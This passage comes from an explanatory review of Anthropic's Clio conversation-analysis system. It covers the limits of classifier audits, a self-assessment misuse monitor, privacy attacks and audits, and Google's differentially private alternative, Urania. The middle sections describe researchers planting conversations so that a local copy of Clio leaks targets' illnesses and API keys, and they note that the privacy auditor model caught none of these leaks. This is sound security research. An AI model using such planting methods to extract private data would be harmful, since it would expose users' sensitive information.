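The false negatives are harder to judge. The classifiers flagged 31% of the role-play conversations, but some of the other 69% may have stayed within the rules, and Clio's descriptions tend to overstate harm. Users in the missed conversations may not have obtained anything harmful, because Claude may have refused, and Anthropic had other classifiers that the study didn't include.

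### How far to trust the concern scores

Tamkin and colleagues test the classifiers against Claude's concern score, which they treat as the correct answer. To justify this, they had people rate the 200 conversations from the summary check on the same scale. The Spearman correlation between the human ratings and Claude's, a measure of how similarly two raters rank items, was high at 0.84. Agreement about rank is the right test because the study compares clusters to find which look worse than others.

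But the classifiers had already flagged half of those conversations, and ranking a mixture of suspicious and ordinary conversations is easier than picking out the few harmful ones in everyday traffic. The sample was an especially weak test for false negatives, because any harmful conversations the classifiers had missed could only be among the 100 chosen at random, and there may have been hardly any.

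Some disagreements between Claude and the classifiers may also not be errors by either, because Claude rated how worrying a conversation was, while the classifiers were meant to detect violations of Anthropic's policy. The scoring instructions give possible self-harm as an example of a 4, but someone who tells Claude about suicidal thoughts needs help and hasn't necessarily broken a rule. The spam network's keyword requests, on the other hand, would probably have scored 1.

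The method can find only errors on which Clio and the classifiers disagree. If neither detects a type of harm, the cluster gets a low concern score and a low flag rate, and looks like a harmless one. The method is therefore good for finding some classifier faults, but it can't estimate the classifiers' overall error rate. Tamkin and colleagues don't report error rates before and after Anthropic acted on the findings, so there is no public measure of how much the classifiers improved.

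### What Clio is likely to miss

Clio is poorly suited to finding a single case of grave misuse, such as one person seeking help with a serious attack. In a cluster of 1,000 conversations, each has a 5% chance of being among the 50 that Claude sees when it names the cluster, and even then the description would probably leave out something so unusual. Dropping the minimum cluster size in safety runs doesn't solve this, because the dangerous conversation may be in a large, otherwise harmless cluster.

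Clio also cannot establish what a user intends, because it analyzes only the conversation and not what the person does afterwards. The same question about a security flaw might come from someone repairing a system or someone planning to break into it. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio cannot prove that a type of abuse is absent, so a run that finds nothing suspicious is only weak reassurance.

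Anthropic therefore needs other methods for individual conversations, and it has recently added one. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude, after each reply, judges whether the conversation involves a harmful request and how urgently a person should review it. With the Claude Fable 5 model, the system caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would still produce about 10,000 false alarms.

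Since June 2026, self-assessment has also found large-scale misuse that other methods had not found. Large-scale abuse can therefore be detected without clustering when the individual conversations look harmful. In the spam case, the individual conversations looked harmless, so only comparing accounts could have exposed the network.

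## Do the privacy protections hold, and what do outsiders say?

Two outside groups tested Clio's privacy in 2026. Researchers at University College London, the University of California, Riverside, and Google Research extracted the illnesses of invented patients from a copy of the system. A team at Imperial College London could not identify anyone from data that Anthropic had prepared for release. Both results can be right because the first group tampered with the conversations going into Clio, while the second studied only its output.

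### An attack on a copy of Clio

Annamalai and colleagues, whose study will appear at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, asked whether an outsider who knows a little about someone could use Clio to learn more. In their attack, the outsider planted conversations among those Clio would analyse, to make a published cluster description reveal something from the target's own conversation. The outsider knew the target's age, sex and one symptom, and wanted to learn their illness.

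The researchers built a local copy of Clio rather than testing the live system. For each of 100 invented patients, they ran it on 1,000 WildChat conversations, one invented medical chat and the planted conversations. As a baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 guessed each patient's illness from a list, using only the facts the attacker already knew, and was right 22% of the time.

The researchers tried two main versions of the attack. In one, a language model read all the descriptions and worked out the most likely illness. In the other, the attacker answered only when a description both matched the target and named an illness.

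| Models running Clio | Illness found by the first version | Targets for which the cautious version gave an answer | Cautious answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| Llama | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The study's headline figure, up to 65% of chats at nearly perfect precision, comes from Qwen, a family of models that Anthropic did not design Clio's prompts for. The figure for Claude is 17%. That is still serious, because the attacker could trust those answers, whereas guessing would have been right for only 4 of the same 17 patients. With only 17 cases, though, the attacker's true error rate could be as high as about 16%.

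The attack depends on private details surviving the first privacy layer, and many did. Claude 3 Haiku's summaries revealed the person's illness in 49% of the medical chats, their sex in 53% and their age in 22%. The model's instructions mention names, places and contact details but not illnesses, and a summary of a medical chat is of little use without the medical problem. Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic's privacy claims are much broader than the examples in the instructions.

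They also tried the attack on API keys, the secret codes that let software use a paid service. With Claude models, they recovered 56 of 100 random 24-character keys. But the invented users had asked for their keys to appear unchanged, which probably made Clio's summaries more likely to copy them.

Clio's last layer, the privacy auditor, did not help. Annamalai and colleagues left it out of the main runs and tested it separately on 163 descriptions from which an attacker who now knew five symptoms had extracted an illness. It flagged none of them and gave more than half the safest score. A stronger auditing model did no better. The auditor's stated reason was that age, sex and a common illness don't identify anyone, which doesn't account for readers who already know whom to look for.

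The attack became much less effective as the number of conversations grew. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the cautious version recovered the illness for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. The last figure represents two patients, so the true rate could be from about 0.2% to 7%. Annamalai and colleagues argue that exposing even a few people is a serious breach. But Anthropic's published studies have used 250,000 conversations or more, and the trend suggests that the attack would succeed less often at that scale.

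The real system also has protections that the copy lacked. The copy discarded clusters with fewer than 50 conversations, but its published pseudocode doesn't check how many accounts they came from. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, wrote in December 2024 that Clio's goal was at least 1,000 users per cluster. If Clio's unpublished minimum is close to 1,000, an attacker would need far more accounts than the experiment implied.

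Annamalai and colleagues reported the weakness to Anthropic, which questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the general risk. Anthropic told them it was exploring better filters for sensitive content and tighter access to Clio. The researchers doubt that such measures will be enough without a formal privacy guarantee.

### The Imperial College audit

Before publishing the results of its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic gave the clusters to Imperial's AI Security and Privacy Lab. It also gave the lab a threat model (a written account of the attacks a system should withstand) and $1,000 in Claude credits, and offered more credits. The lab had two weeks to identify users or find another violation of the threat model. Anthropic reports that the lab did neither.

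The lab did link one cluster to a popular open-source software project, because the cluster's description kept wording distinctive of that tool. Anthropic doesn't count this as a privacy violation, since it exposed no identifiable person, small group or organisation. But the link shows that distinctive wording can get through every layer of protection, including manual review by Anthropic's staff. Besides raising the minimum cluster sizes, Anthropic plans to make descriptions less likely to repeat such wording and to try the lab's linking method itself on future releases.

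The threat model is demanding in some ways. It assumes that the attacker knows how Clio works, can use any public information and has the most capable AI models. An attack can succeed without singling anyone out. For example, it might be enough to narrow a cluster about ending a relationship down to twenty real people. However, the model also assumes that the attacker is an outsider with no access to Anthropic's unpublished data.

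The audit is good evidence that the released clusters don't readily expose anyone. It is weaker evidence of how well Clio's automated layers work, because Anthropic's staff had already redacted or removed some clusters. It also doesn't show what would happen if someone planted conversations, because the lab was not asked to try that.

### Could someone plant conversations in the real system?

Anthropic counts inferring that a particular person has a serious medical condition as a privacy harm, so the two sides agree that a successful attack of this kind would be a breach. They disagree about whether anyone could carry it out.

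Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible, but says the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's sampling window only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough cluster, and pass automated and human review.

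Annamalai and colleagues respond that the pilot weakens this argument. Outside researchers, or people they know, may learn about a study's design in advance, and they can read the results once they are published. Anthropic's threat model covers a malicious researcher who tries to misuse the study's questions, but not one who also plants conversations. Privacy then depends mainly on how hard it is to insert enough conversations, potentially millions, and Annamalai and colleagues point out that abusers reportedly already operate at that scale.

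Sampling is the best part of Anthropic's case. Suppose a study draws 250,000 conversations from 25 million. The target's conversation has a 1% chance of being included, and an attacker can't raise that by planting more conversations. If the attack worked 2% of the time on included conversations, as it did among 100,000 conversations, the chance of exposing a chosen person would be about 1 in 5,000. Keeping the timing of studies secret gives weaker protection, because some studies are predictable. For example, anyone could have guessed that Anthropic would analyse political conversations before the 2026 midterms.

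A targeted attack on the real system therefore looks unlikely to succeed, mostly because of the system's scale and random sampling rather than because Claude reliably removes private details. A better test would be to plant both invented patients and attack conversations in a live run, then ask outsiders to recover the patients' illnesses.

### Google's formal alternative and its costs

In *Urania*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn that Clio's privacy instructions may work less well when its models change. Urania is a Google system that writes cluster descriptions from differentially private keywords.

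Like Clio, Urania summarises conversations and turns the summaries into points. It then finds cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means, adds noise to the cluster sizes and drops clusters that appear too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords and adds a random whole number x to each count, with probability proportional to

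e^(−ε|x|/5),

where ε is the privacy budget for this step. A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. At ε = 5 the noise typically changes a count by about 1.4, and at ε = 1 by about 7, so one person's unusual keyword is unlikely to stand out. Only the keywords that are most common after the noise go to the model that writes the description.

Liu and colleagues tested four settings on LMSYS-Chat-1M, one of the public datasets Anthropic also used. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private Clio also appeared in Urania's results. The budgets for the separate steps add up, so the total ε in the table is the sum of the budgets they list for finding clusters, measuring their sizes, building the keyword list and counting keywords.

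| Total ε | Most that one conversation can multiply the probability of a result (e^ε) | Topics retained |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | About 24 million | 72% |
| 14 | About 1.2 million | 46% |
| 8 | About 3,000 | 27% |
| 5 | About 150 | 8% |

These ratios omit a small extra allowance for failure. Even the strictest setting gives only a weak formal guarantee, yet it reduced the number of clusters from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which topics had disappeared. That would be a serious drawback in a tool meant to find unexpected uses.

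AI judges nevertheless preferred Urania's descriptions to the simplified Clio's in 62–70% of comparisons, perhaps because Urania's were more focused. But both systems did poorly when a judge scored the descriptions separately, averaging below 1.4 out of 5.

The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so someone who discusses the same illness in ten conversations could have ten times the privacy loss, measured in ε.

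Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania. With Claude models, the cautious attacker's answers were correct 48% of the time at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. Neither setting offers a meaningful formal guarantee, so the improvement came from the noise, which sometimes put an unrelated disease in the description. With Qwen models at ε = 50, the answers were still always correct. Differential privacy therefore helps only if ε is small enough.

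A recent Google study suggests that small values of ε are practical with enough data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) applied Urania to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. The total ε was at most 0.04, so including any one conversation could make a result at most about 4% more likely.

Random sampling probably helped them as well. If each conversation has a probability q of selection, and the analysis of the sample has a budget of ε, the guarantee for the full set of conversations improves to

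ε′ = ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)).

For example, with ε = 1 and a 2% chance of selection, ε′ is about 0.034. Sampling makes an attack on Clio harder for the same reason, but Clio has no formal privacy guarantee for sampling to strengthen.

The Google study produced roughly 800 clusters, some quite specific, such as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". But the noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used in different categories. The study covered only image requests and didn't compare its clusters with a non-private analysis, so it can't show how many topics Urania missed. The results weaken the view that formal privacy is impractical for this kind of work, but they don't show that Urania could replace Clio.

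Google competes with Anthropic, and Peter Kairouz of Google Research is an author of both *Urania* and the attack study. That is a reason to read the papers' comparisons carefully, but the weaknesses they describe follow from Clio's published design.

### How people reacted to Clio

Some people may object to Clio however well it protects their identities. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that users might find it invasive and trust AI assistants less as a result. They also warned of a risk to group privacy, because a cluster could reveal something sensitive about a community without exposing any one member. They addressed the concern about trust mainly by publishing how Clio works and what it finds.

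Anthropic consulted experts in privacy, safety and civil liberties while developing Clio. It says the discussions led it to expand its tests in different languages and explain the privacy protections more clearly. The experts also raised government access to data, a concern because the version of Clio used for safety work can trace results to accounts. The paper's account of these meetings leaves out the organisations' names and what Anthropic did about that concern. Deep Ganguli, one of Clio's developers, described the trade-off between insight and privacy in the news feature *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*: "you can have a ton of insight by having no privacy".

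Early commentary was mostly favourable. *What LLM Users Want*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, compared Clio to Google Trends and said it analysed real use "without compromising privacy", but reported no independent test of that claim. Willison's post was more descriptive. He was particularly interested in a remark by Clio's developers that they looked for topics on which Claude refused too often, then paid people to write new training examples on them. The developers stressed that they did not train on users' own conversations.

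Some of Anthropic's public claims about Clio are more careful than others. Its help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, says testing has validated that research outputs "contain no identifiable private information". Tamkin and colleagues say only that their evaluations suggest leaks are unlikely. The evidence supports the more cautious claim, since no test can rule out every leak and the attack on the copy produced some.

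### The change in training policy

When Anthropic announced Clio, it said its models were "not trained on user conversations by default". That sentence was still on the announcement page in June 2025. By April 2026, it was gone, and the page had a notice about new consumer terms instead.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), introduced on 28 August 2025, lets people with Free, Pro and Max accounts choose whether Anthropic may train models on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users had to choose by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. If users allow training, Anthropic keeps the data for five years instead of 30 days. The change doesn't apply to business customers or developers using the API.

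Anthropic presents its move to train on consumer chats as giving users a choice. Loizos (2025), in *Anthropic users face a new choice*, described it as an opt-out and called it "a massive update" because Anthropic had not previously trained on those chats.

Users kept this choice after a July 2026 privacy policy update, but it has exceptions. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic may still use conversations flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team. If someone rates a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic may store the whole conversation for up to five years and train on it. It doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude, even if the user has allowed training. Turning the setting off stops future training on a user's chats, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* explains that it doesn't remove those chats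 from models already trained or in training.

Training and Clio are separate uses of the same conversations, and Anthropic doesn't describe the training setting as a way to opt out of Clio. In the 2026 pilot, Anthropic limited the Claude Code sample to consumers who had allowed their data to be used to improve models, but it mentions no such limit for the Claude.ai samples. Someone who has refused training therefore can't assume that their chats are excluded from Clio.
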